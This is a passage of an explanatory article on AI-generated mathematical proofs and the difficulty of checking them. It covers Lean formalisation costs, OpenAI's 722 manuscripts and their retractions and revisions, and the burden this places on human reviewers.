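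The drawback is the work of translating the proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise, mainly because it relied on a deep earlier result that nobody had yet put into Lean. The amount of work varies a lot. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said that its model needed about 88 hours to produce a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 more to formalise and verify it. Petrov and colleagues also point out that a trivial slip can make Lean reject an argument that a human reader would accept.

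### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* counts 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from roughly 4,000 problems posed to the model. Many had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors, which it promised to fix quickly.

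Mint reports, citing Retraction Watch, that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. The proof checker Lean would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct problems in their proofs, statements, assumptions or citations. A checker can find the faults in the proofs, but it may accept a badly chosen assumption.

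About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the collection to prove correct or fixable. He worries about the results that nobody has formalised, and thinks some of their proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

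Those proofs need human readers, and few people are qualified to read them. If a specialist needed two working days for each manuscript, one person would take about six years to read all 722. The model, by contrast, used computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro for an average result. The writing can also be hard to follow. Infobae relays a mathematician's account of a colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his own favourite problems.
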